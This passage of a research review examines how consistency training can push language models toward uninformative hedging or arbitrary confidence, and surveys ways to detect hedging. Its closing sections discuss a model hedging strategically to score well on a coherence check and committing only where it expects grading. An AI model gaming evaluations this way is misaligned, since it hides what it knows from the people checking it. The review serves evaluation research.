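The arithmetic of shrinkage explains the collapse to 0.5 but not the collapse to extremes. The collapse to extremes may result from how language models produce probabilities. The model computes a score and converts it to a probability with an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. If a change of wording adds 0.2 to the score, measured in log odds, a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.55, but a probability of 0.99 rises only to about 0.992.

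A model can therefore nearly eliminate small errors by pushing its probabilities toward 0 and 1, as long as it keeps a statement and its negation at opposite ends. If it sometimes confuses the two, assigning both 0.5 is safer. Small differences between runs early in training might determine which strategy a model learns.

### Adding questions with known answers

Dragonevskiy had expected this kind of collapse, because nothing tied the probabilities in the bets to the truth. The next experiment added a Brier penalty on the statements in the bets whose truth was known (the anchor set). Statements about made-up things were not in this set. Dragonevskiy also cut the weight on the coherence penalty from 1 to 0.3, scored each run on accuracy and coherence every 200 steps, and kept the best version.

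Success required eight of ten runs to meet the stability bar, and exactly eight did. Of the other two, one had clearly deteriorated and one answered 84.0 percent of the chains correctly, below the bar of 85 percent. The penalized runs did about as well as the control on facts, answering 91.4 percent of the chains correctly compared with 94.0 percent for the control, a small difference relative to the variation between runs. Four more runs with the anchor set and the original penalty weight of 1 answered 95.1 percent of the chains correctly.

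These figures are weaker evidence for the anchor set than they may seem. Two of four runs collapsed without it, and one of 14 clearly deteriorated with it. If the anchor made no difference, the chance that at least two of the three bad runs would be among the four without it is still about 11 percent. Keeping the best version of each run may also have saved some that later collapsed. The anchor probably did help, since there are good theoretical grounds to expect it, but 18 runs are too few to measure by how much.

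A later experiment dropped the penalty and kept the anchor, to find out which of the two made the answers more coherent.

| | Control | Anchor only | Anchor and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation violation (median) | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Violation between formats (mean) | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

The anchor alone did not improve agreement between the two formats, so the improvement there came from the penalty. The anchor helped on negation because it also taught the model the right answers to the negated statements.

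### Larger and different models

The same settings were less stable on Qwen2.5-7B. Negation violations fell from 0.118 to zero, but one of four runs got only 51.3 percent of the facts right, and another narrowly missed the stability threshold. Dragonevskiy then halved the weight on coherence in two runs and raised the weight on the anchor from 0.5 to 0.8 in two others. None of these four runs collapsed.

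This may mean that larger models need different weights, as Dragonevskiy suggests. But if each run had a one-in-four chance of collapsing, all four would avoid it about 32 percent of the time anyway. The new runs also got 76 to 80 percent of the facts right, slightly less than the 79 to 83 percent in the two healthy runs with the original settings.

Dragonevskiy repeated the experiment on Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from a different family. The mean negation violation fell from 0.221 to 0.076, the violation between formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061, and the share of correct facts rose from 77.6 to 82.2 percent.

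| Model | Anchor set | Penalized runs | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, weight 1 | No | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, weight 0.3 | Yes | 10 | 2, one narrowly |
| Qwen2.5-7B, same settings | Yes | 4 | 2, one narrowly |
| Qwen2.5-7B, new settings | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Yes | 6 | 1 |

The Phi model also had not just memorized one phrase. When Dragonevskiy replaced the Russian for "it is not the case that" with the Russian for "it is false that", which did not appear in training, the trained model's median violation was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for the control.

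Another version used a small neural network as the bettor. It had to choose among eight unlabeled bets, four of them genuine and four decoys that could never guarantee a profit. It learned to put about 75 percent of its stake on the genuine ones, and the small Qwen model trained against it became about as coherent as before. That model got 83.6 percent of the facts right but only 73.5 percent of the chains, close to its score before any training. Dragonevskiy attributes this to the instability of training two networks against each other. It could also be a milder form of the earlier loss of truth-tracking, which appeared on the same questions.

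### Low violations and near-certainty

Before any training, Dragonevskiy had measured the violations of four existing models on 600 groups of related statements, planning to abandon the project if the median was below 0.05 for all of them. All four medians were below that threshold, at 0.024 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, about zero for the 3B and 7B versions, and 0.019 for SmolLM3-3B, which is from another family. Dragonevskiy accepted this result for the original measure but looked at why the medians were so low.

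One explanation is that a model can pass most of the checks by giving every statement a probability of 1. Paraphrases then agree, a conjunction is as likely as its parts, and the conclusion of every chain is as likely as its premises. The model fails only the negation check, where it contradicts itself completely, so the median inconsistency over all the checks can still be near zero.

To test this, Dragonevskiy calculated what the paper calls informativeness,

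1 − H(p)/H(0.5),

where H is entropy.

| Probability | Informativeness |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.70 or 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 or 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.92 |

Despite its name, this measures how confident an answer is, not how much information it carries. Like sharpness, it doesn't depend on outcomes, so a model that picks answers at random and gives them with complete certainty gets the maximum score of 1.

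Qwen2.5-7B scored close to 1 almost everywhere. Even at the tenth percentile its score was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the check, which corresponds to probabilities of at least about 0.95 or at most about 0.05. The model's low violation score therefore can't result from hedging, but it isn't good evidence of knowledge either. On which of two mountains is higher, it gave near-certain probabilities to contradictory answers, and its median violation was 0.43, when the most a bettor can guarantee from a pair of statements is 0.5. Its median violation on capital cities was close to zero.

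SmolLM3-3B behaved more sensibly. It was much more confident about real things than about made-up ones, so a low violation score doesn't always come with near-certainty.

These results are for models before Dragonevskiy's training, and the paper gives no informativeness figures for the trained models. This is the study's main gap, because its accuracy figures wouldn't reveal shrinkage. The anchor discourages unjustified hedging on the facts it covers, but only the coherence penalty applied to the made-up statements.

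Judging by one result, the trained Phi model was probably almost certain about most statements that used the training wording. Its median negation violation on them was 0.0000076, so the probabilities it gave a statement and its negation typically added up to 1 with an error of about 0.000015. Probabilities extremely close to 1 and 0 easily produce an error that small, whereas probabilities such as 0.73 and 0.27 would have to match to nearly five decimal places. Some of that certainty may be justified, since many of the statements concerned simple facts, but the model still got about 18 percent of the held-out facts wrong.

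The study has other limits. Dragonevskiy is the only author, and no outside expert has reviewed it. An internal review used language models as referees. Dragonevskiy kept the success criteria in his or her own dated files, not in a public registry. No model had more than 7 billion parameters, and the test statements came from the same templates as the training statements. The probability measurements were also fragile. In one early run, a Cyrillic answer option shared its first token with the Russian word for "true", which inverted the answers, and Dragonevskiy had to discard the run. But Dragonevskiy reports the missed criteria as failures, which makes the positive results easier to believe.

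### Other ways of training for consistency

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained models to agree with their own later answers. They asked a model the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, each time showing it its earlier answers. A coherent forecaster's current probability should equal the average of its future probabilities (the martingale property). The model's probabilities instead drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

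The training loss moved the early probabilities toward the later ones, which reduced the drift in both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. But a model also doesn't drift if it always gives every option the same probability or always puts all the probability on the same option, and the loss is no lower for a model that answers correctly.

Kim and colleagues didn't measure decisiveness directly, but they reported the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Lower scores are better. The table compares the original models, prompted in the ordinary way, with the trained models, whose prompts also included five of the original model's answers.

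| Questions | Llama, original | Llama, trained | OLMo, original | OLMo, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 3.04 | 0.79 | 1.15 | 1.75 |
| ARC (school science) | 2.45 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| TinyMMLU (mixed subjects) | 5.49 | 1.27 | 1.58 | 1.68 |

Accuracy changed by at most about 2 percentage points in any row, so the differences must come mainly from confidence. Llama made far fewer extremely confident mistakes after training, while OLMo's score got somewhat worse on all three sets of questions.

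Even the improvement in Llama may not be due to the training. The untrained Llama scored between 0.76 and 1.07 when Kim and colleagues gave it the same five answers and averaged over a long sequence of new ones. The training was also very light, using 20 groups of questions for Llama and 12 for OLMo. So the study shows that reducing drift needn't cause a collapse, but it doesn't show a consistent effect on confidence. Kim and colleagues warn that the method stabilizes a model's beliefs whether or not they are correct.

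Some earlier work provides less evidence about hedging. Dragonevskiy reports that Betz and Richardson (2023) trained models to hold coherent probabilities using synthetic text, and that Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) used losses tied to fixed sets of facts and rules. Correct facts in a loss can partly serve as an anchor set. Self-CTRL, which trained a model's stated rules to match its behavior, came closer to testing decisiveness because it measured how well another model could use those rules to predict refusals.

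*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* proposes rewarding consistent reasoning as well as correct forecasts. It argues that a model can get many yes-or-no forecasts right by luck, so the outcome alone is weak evidence of whether the model reasoned well. This is a position paper, and its proposal is not evidence of what such a reward would do. The paper also warns that training on outcomes for too long can push forecasts toward 0 or 100 percent, so consistency rewards are not the only ones that risk producing arbitrary confidence.

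### Models trained on answers and tested for coherence later

Training on outcomes can also produce noncommittal answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, the model had to name an answer, such as the next prime minister of Ukraine, and state a probability q that it was right. One version of the reward was 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the best guess has probability c of being right, giving it with q = c yields an average reward of c², while replying "Unknown" with q = 0 yields 0.

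| Chance that the guess is right | Average reward | Average reward with a bonus of 1 for a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0525 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.44 |

An honest guess always scores higher than "Unknown", but only slightly higher on hard questions. The model trained on this reward replied "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40 percent of samples. Adding a bonus of 1 for a right answer cut that to about 4 percent and improved accuracy. The bonus doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so the model has the same incentive to report it honestly. Rewarding accuracy alone made the model so overconfident that it would have scored better by always stating a probability of 0.

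So even a proper scoring rule can leave a model hedging if it provides too little incentive to search for a better answer, and a consistency reward provides none. Unlike most of the studies above, this one measured noncommittal answers directly, and the fix was simple once the researchers could see the problem.

The final model, trained with the bonus, also became more consistent overall, although its reward did not include consistency. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper's main text reports a 44 percent improvement on arbitrage violations, while its detailed results show 15 percent.

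Two recent studies of models that return probabilities instead of text offer better evidence that coherence doesn't require hedging. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a closed model that TypeSafe says it trained with reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions. They gave it 160 items, each with three possible labels, and asked separately whether each label was right and whether it was wrong. The sum of the two probabilities for a label differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose open-weight model, the average difference was 0.293 when they read the probabilities from its first token and 0.122 when the model wrote them out.

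Several checks suggest that Jev wasn't just hedging. Its answers were on average 0.337 away from 0.5, slightly farther than Qwen's first-token probabilities, which averaged 0.317. On pairs where the two models gave a label similar probabilities, the average error was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen. Jev's most probable label matched the reference label in 63.8 percent of items, and Qwen's in 56.3 percent. Jev's errors were also largest when its answers were close to 0.5, the opposite of what we would expect if it had become coherent by hedging.

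Still, Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, so it wasn't fully coherent. The comparison also can't show that training for calibrated decisions made Jev more coherent, because the two models differ in many other ways and Jev's architecture and training details are not public.

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, describe a family of decision models whose training is better documented. They trained most sizes on about 2.7 million examples with known answers, without a consistency reward. Afterwards they turned each option of a multiple-choice question into a separate yes-or-no question and added the probabilities of "yes", which should total 1. The total differed from 1 by an average of 0.25 for the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) and 0.04 for the largest (27 billion).

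A model could get a gap of zero by giving every option equal probability, but another test showed that these models were using the evidence. When Zhuang and colleagues removed a sentence or paragraph that supported the right answer, that answer's probability fell in 90 to 97 percent of cases, by an average of 0.29 to 0.61 depending on the model. Adding an irrelevant sentence or removing an irrelevant paragraph changed the average probability by less than 0.015.

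We can't attribute the smaller gap to size alone, because the largest model was also trained on fewer examples and a different mix of data. The developers also did the testing themselves. But the result fits the theory that a model can become more coherent by learning to give correct answers, without becoming less decisive.

### Less decisive or too confident?

Consistency training can make a model arbitrarily confident or less decisive. Dragonevskiy saw both effects when the penalized statements had no anchor. Arbitrary confidence may be at least as common as hedging. The model that Shafayat and colleagues rewarded for agreeing with itself also settled on one answer instead of hedging. The trained Phi model's tiny violations also suggest near-certainty, though less directly.

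Neither shrinkage nor overconfidence seems inevitable when training supplies enough known answers. Most of Dragonevskiy's anchored runs stayed accurate. The earlier result from Yuan and colleagues is better evidence, because they used the Brier score, which would reveal both effects.

The evidence is thin, however. Dragonevskiy's results come from 36 penalized runs, all on small models and by one author. Kim and colleagues tested two models with very little training, and their results conflict. None of these studies measured how far each model's probabilities were from 0.5 before and after consistency training, separately for questions with and without known answers. Researchers could easily do this with Dragonevskiy's informativeness measure, if they reported it together with the Brier score so that confident mistakes didn't count as an improvement.

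## Telling honest uncertainty from hedging

An evaluator can't tell from a model's answer of 0.5 on the Clean Rivers Bill alone whether the model is hedging. To find out, the evaluator has to compare the answer with something else, such as the model's answer when it must pick a side, its answer when hedging is penalized more, or its internal activations.

### Known answers and forced choices

An evaluator can start by mixing resolved questions into the batch. A calibration curve on those questions catches some hedges but can miss a model that always answers 0.5. Suppose that before consistency training, a model gave 0.8 to 50 events, of which 40 happened, and 0.2 to another 50, of which 10 happened. After training, it gives 0.5 to all 100. It is still calibrated, since 50 of the 100 happened, but its Brier score has worsened from 0.16 to 0.25 because it no longer reports the information that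 separated the likely events from the unlikely ones.

A forced choice can reveal such information without an older copy of the model. The evaluator repeats the questions that the model answered with 0.5 or "I don't know" and accepts only "yes" or "no". A model with no information will be right about half the time. If it is right 80 percent of the time, it has information that its first answers left out.

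This takes a reasonable number of questions, because a model that guesses has about a 5 percent chance of getting at least 8 out of 10 right. The right answer also has to be "yes" about as often as "no", or a model can score well by always picking the more common answer. A model that scores 80 percent may have hedged on only some of the questions where it answered 0.5. It might know 60 of 100 answers for certain and get 20 of the other 40 right by guessing, in which case 0.5 was an honest answer for those 40.

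In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5 percent of the problems, although it was never correct, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the problems the models had answered "Unknown", this time without that option, the models got about 66 percent of them right.

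Ling and colleagues conclude that the models were biased toward "Unknown" rather than unable to answer, which is only partly right. A score of 66 percent is what we would expect if the models could answer 32 percent of the questions and guessed on the rest. Removing the "Unknown" option also gives away information. If a model fails to find a proof of the conclusion, "Unknown" is a reasonable answer, but once that option is gone, the model can infer that "false" is more likely than "true". Forecasts, such as whether a bill will become law by a given date, don't have this problem because there are only two possible outcomes.

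Asking the models why they had declined did not help. Their stated reason in 94.6 to 100 percent of cases was that the problem was unanswerable, but every problem had an answer.

### Changing what an answer costs

An honest probability shouldn't depend on how the grader awards points. An evaluator can therefore ask the same question under different stated rules, for example that contradictions lose points or that only accuracy counts. If a model gives a bill a 0.5 probability of passing under the first rule and 0.8 under the second, at least one of the answers isn't its honest estimate. The evaluator can use resolved questions to check which rule produces better forecasts.

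Declining to answer is different, because it should depend on the consequences of a wrong answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. GPT-4o got 63.7 percent right when it had to choose an option. When it could also abstain, it did so on 56.6 percent of the questions, and answered 30.0 percent correctly and 13.4 percent incorrectly. Assuming the option to abstain didn't otherwise change its answers, it would have answered about 60 percent of the abstained questions correctly, compared with 69 percent of those it did answer.

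GPT-4o clearly had information about many of the questions it declined, though less than its 60 percent accuracy on them suggests. Some wrong options were easy to rule out, such as "Golden Gate" as the winner of an engineering award, so even a poorly informed model could beat the 25 percent expected from random guessing. The prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". When GPT-4o's confidence was about 77 percent, it answered half the time. If that was the threshold the prompt called for, declining a question with a 60 percent chance of success was the right policy and not a hedge.

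In another part of the study, the researchers told each model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100 percent. Whether a model abstained depended strongly on both the threshold and its previously measured confidence, so the models were adjusting how cautious they were.

A model that doesn't respond to the threshold is harder to interpret. With the original prompt, Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, abstained on fewer than 5 percent of the questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80 percent of the questions at a threshold of 100 percent. An evaluator who had tried only the original prompt might have concluded that Gemma couldn't adjust to the threshold.

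One prompt in *I-CALM* (2026), a study of how announced payoffs affect abstention, allows a model to reply "I don't know" but then requires its best guess. The guess can show whether the model was leaning toward an answer, although writing "I don't know" first may affect which guess it makes.

### Adding and removing related questions

If a model hedges because of a coherence check, its answers may change when it can detect that a check is likely. An evaluator can ask about the Clean Rivers Bill alone in one session, and with the opposite question and a paraphrase in another. A third session should pair it with unrelated questions, to measure the effect of a longer prompt. If the model's average answer over many sessions is 0.80 alone, 0.79 with unrelated questions and 0.55 with the related ones, the related questions seem to be causing the hedge.

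But seeing related questions can also improve a forecast, because the model can compare its estimates and correct an error. If 0.55 is the better forecast, the model has corrected itself instead of hedging. Over many resolved questions, a correction should improve the Brier score and a hedge should make it worse.

This test will also miss a model that hedges all the time. In most consistency training, the model answers each question without seeing the related ones. If it learns to shrink its answers, it will probably shrink them in every session, so adding or removing questions will make no difference.

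*Second Guess* (2026) asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding "I don't know" to the options the second time, and treats the model as uncertain if its answer changes. This can reveal that an answer is less stable than it looked, but a model that gives the same hedge both times would pass.

### Comparing stated confidence with repeated answers

The variation among repeated answers, which semantic entropy measures, can also show whether a model's wording matches its uncertainty. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, used it to score the faithfulness of a model's answers. They sampled 20 further answers to each question and defined the model's confidence as the share that didn't contradict its first answer. A second model estimated how certain the first answer sounded, from 0 to 1. The faithfulness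 score is 1 minus the gap between the two numbers.

Suppose a model answers that a bridge opened "possibly in 1931", which sounds about 50 percent certain. If 18 of the 20 other answers agree, the model's confidence is 0.9 and the answer's faithfulness is 0.6, so "possibly" was a hedge. If only 10 agree, the model's confidence is 0.5, which matches the wording, and the answer's faithfulness is 1.

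To compare models, Yona, Aharoni and Geva averaged the score over ten equal ranges of confidence. Without special instructions, the GPT and Gemini models they tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because they sounded certain about everything. Asking for hedges raised the best scores to 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.70 for Gemini Ultra. Even with that instruction, the models hedged some answers they were confident about and sounded certain when they weren't confident about others.

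Training has worked better than prompting. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers from a model to each of several thousand questions. They added a phrase to each answer, ranging from "impossible" to "certain", to reflect how many of the other answers agreed with it, then fine-tuned the model on the results. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. On PopQA, a set of questions often about obscure people and works, OLMo2 13B's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78, while its accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points.

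These scores are less impressive next to what a model could get by putting "possibly" before every answer. If "possibly" sounds 50 percent certain, the average gap is 0.25 and the score is 0.75.

| Answers to PopQA | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Always sounding certain | 0.50 |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 0.63 |
| Gemini Ultra, best prompt | 0.70 |
| "Possibly" before every answer | 0.75 |
| OLMo2 13B after training | 0.78 |

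Eikema and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence. A model that always sounds certain does score 0.5, but one that always hedges does not. A developer who used this score as a reward could therefore end up with a model that hedges on every answer. The trained OLMo2 instead used the full range of phrases, although more than half of its answers came with "impossible" or "almost impossible". Those are odd phrases to attach to one's own answer, but the model got only 22 percent of the questions right.

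Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to give a numerical confidence that matched the agreement among their sampled answers. Training also rewarded correctness and gave extra weight to good responses whose faithfulness the model had predicted accurately. On a revised faithfulness score, averaged over ten sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. Larger models scored lower even with special prompts, at 0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The trained models' stated confidence tracked their actual confidence at both high and low levels, so they were not hedging every answer equally.

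A model might also use hedging words consistently but in its own way, for example by writing "perhaps" whenever it is 80 percent confident. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets by measuring the average confidence behind each phrase. These averages predicted the confidence behind new uses of a phrase with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 within the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on a different one. Much of the apparent consistency in how models ranked phrases across datasets came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. With unhedged sentences left out, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. So an evaluator can't reliably learn what a model means by "perhaps" from resolved questions on one subject and apply it to another.

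Comparing how confident an answer sounds with how well repeated answers agree has the same weaknesses as semantic entropy. A popular misconception or consistency training can make a model give the same answer every time, and a confident answer would then score as faithful while honest doubt would score as hedging.

For yes-or-no questions, the evaluator has to make the model choose yes or no repeatedly, because if the model always answers "0.5", sampling its stated probability shows no variation. But a model that always picks heads when forced to call a coin toss would look certain, even though its answer of 0.5 was right.

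### Looking inside the model

An evaluator with access to a model's activations can train a probe on questions with known answers and apply it to other questions where the model answers 0.5. If the probe gets 75 of 100 such questions right, the activations contain information that is missing from the model's answers.

The experiments with Contrast-Consistent Search showed that a probe may track something other than truth, such as another person's opinion. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, add that truth probes generalize poorly to new kinds of question. A probe might therefore fail on forecasts because it is poorly suited to them, even if the model leans toward an answer. Even when a probe succeeds, it shows only that the information is present, not that the model could have used it in its answer.

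Steering tests whether an internal signal affects the answer. Kumaran and colleagues took the average activations of Gemma 3 27B on questions it answered confidently and subtracted those on questions it answered less confidently. Adding the difference while the model processed new questions reduced abstention, and subtracting it increased abstention. Abstention ranged from 7.0 percent, where 53.7 percent of the model's answers were correct, to 66.5 percent, where 59.2 percent were correct. These figures imply that the model could get about half of the extra questions right when it abstained less, so at the higher rate it was declining many questions it had some information about.

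The researchers attribute about two thirds of the effect to changes in confidence and a quarter to changes in the rule for when to answer. The distinction matters because a model may become more cautious without losing any information. However, their measure of confidence includes the probability of the "abstain" option, and that probability largely determines whether the model abstains. They also chose the questions for the steering signal by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining. The signal may therefore represent willingness to answer as much as confidence.

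### Wrong answers without a hedge

Models can also hedge too little. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and one that left out the person or thing the question was about, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in only about a third of the incomplete cases. When they answered the incomplete questions, they were wrong 52.0 percent of the time, compared with 39.1 percent for the complete ones.

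The wording gave readers little warning that an answer was wrong. Across both versions, 75.3 percent of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0 percent versus 40.2 percent), but the models hedged too rarely for this to help readers much. A randomly chosen wrong answer sounded less certain than a randomly chosen right one only 56 percent of the time, counting ties as half. This measure, called AUROC, would be 50 percent by chance.

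The 75.3 percent figure may overstate the problem somewhat. The raters counted answers with "likely" or "generally" as unhedged, along with plain statements, and the prompt asked the models to be concise. Only 2.1 percent of wrong answers used strongly confident words such as "definitely", but a wrong answer stated plainly can mislead a reader as easily as an emphatic one.

Penalizing every hedge would make this worse. The published figures imply that the models gave about 1,170 answers and hedged about 200 of them, of which 128 were wrong. If training removed all the hedges without changing the answers, the 72 right answers would sound more confident, but so would the 128 wrong ones, and readers would lose the only sign that those answers were doubtful.

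Yona, Geva and Matias propose defining hallucinations as confident errors, which excludes errors that are suitably hedged. They add that the hedge has to reflect the model's confidence in that particular answer, because a model that hedges everything gives the reader no information. A penalty could likewise apply to the gap between the confidence a model's wording expresses and its measured confidence. This would discourage both bluffing and hedging, although the uniform hedger's 0.75 shows that the choice of formula matters.

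### When the lean has gone

Consistency training may remove information from a model, not just stop the model from reporting it. The trained model then does no better than chance in a forced choice, and a probe may not find the information either. The model's answer of 0.5 is honest, but only because training made the model worse. A developer can detect this by keeping a copy of the original model and giving both versions the same forced choice.

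| What happened | Original model right | Trained model right |
|---|---|---|
| It never had the information | about 50% | about 50% |
| Training changed only what it reports | 80% | 80% |
| Training removed the information | 80% | about 50% |

The last row could also mean that the model still has the information but no longer uses it, even when it has to choose. Training the model further on a few unrelated questions with known answers could help test this. If accuracy on the original questions quickly returns to 80 percent, the model probably still had the information, since the new questions couldn't have supplied it.

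Yona, Geva and Matias cite evidence that models are well calibrated after learning to predict text but become more overconfident when developers train them to be helpful and safe. A developer who wants to know how much confidence a model's information supports may therefore need a copy saved before the helpfulness and safety training.

### Questions nobody can grade

An evaluator can force a model to choose "yes" or "no" on a forecast about 2035, but can't score the choice until the outcome is known. The other comparisons can still show that the model leans toward "yes", but not whether the lean reflects evidence or just a habit of choosing "yes". If it is only a habit, the model is right to leave it out of its stated probability.

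When a question hasn't resolved yet, the best substitute is to test the model on resolved questions of the same kind. If a model answers 0.5 on past elections but picks the winner 80 percent of the time when forced to choose, it is probably hedging on future elections too. This inference is weaker for questions unlike any that have resolved, such as the effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet.

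The model may also treat the resolved questions differently from the others, because it learned their outcomes in training or because their dates or wording reveal which set they belong to. An evaluator can train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart from their text. If the classifier succeeds, the model may be able to tell them apart too, and good results on the resolved questions are then weak evidence about the others. A classifier's failure doesn't rule this out, since the model might notice a difference that the classifier missed.

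### Strategy or learned habit

A model hedges strategically if it represents the check in some way and gives noncommittal answers because they score well on it. Hedging can also be a learned habit, which requires only that training made such answers more common. Both can produce the same answer of 0.5, and none of the tests for missing information can distinguish them.

If a model hedges strategically, its hedging should change with the situation. When a prompt describes a new grading rule, unlike any in training, that penalizes hedging, a strategic model should hedge less from the first question, while a model that hedges out of habit should continue until further training changes it. A strategic model should also hedge more when it has reason to expect a check, even if the wording of the question stays the same. Stronger evidence would be an internal signal for "a grader will compare these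 answers" that increases hedging when researchers strengthen it and reduces hedging when they remove it. Written reasoning that mentions the check would also suggest that the hedging is strategic, but its absence wouldn't rule this out.

Hedging that follows superficial features of the prompt is more likely to be a habit than a sign of honest uncertainty. Yona, Geva and Matias warn that models could learn a rule such as "always hedge when the prompt contains rare entities" without sensing their own uncertainty. An evaluator could test for this by replacing a rare name with a common one, keeping the model's accuracy the same, and checking whether it hedges less.

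In some of Ling and colleagues' results, abstaining looks like a habit. Offering an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" in place of "Unknown" had almost the same effect, and on 66 percent of the problems where a model had abstained, it abstained again in all three repeats. In one family of models, the effect arose mainly from training on example answers. But the habit also seems to depend partly on real uncertainty, since the models abstained more on longer proofs and chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the correct answer. One model's output also described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

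The results for GPT-4o show more control. Its confidence predicted whether it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's topic or wording. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this, together with the threshold experiments, as evidence that models use their confidence to decide when to answer. But the prompt stated the threshold, and following an instruction doesn't suggest that a model would hide which answer it leans toward to pass a check nobody had mentioned.

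When a model hedges after consistency training, habit is a better default explanation than strategy because it assumes less about the model. Which explanation is right affects how far a developer can trust a repair. Rewarding committed answers on varied questions should weaken a habit more or less everywhere. But a strategic model could learn to commit only where it expects to be graded, so the developer would have to repeat the forced choices on questions that don't look like a test.
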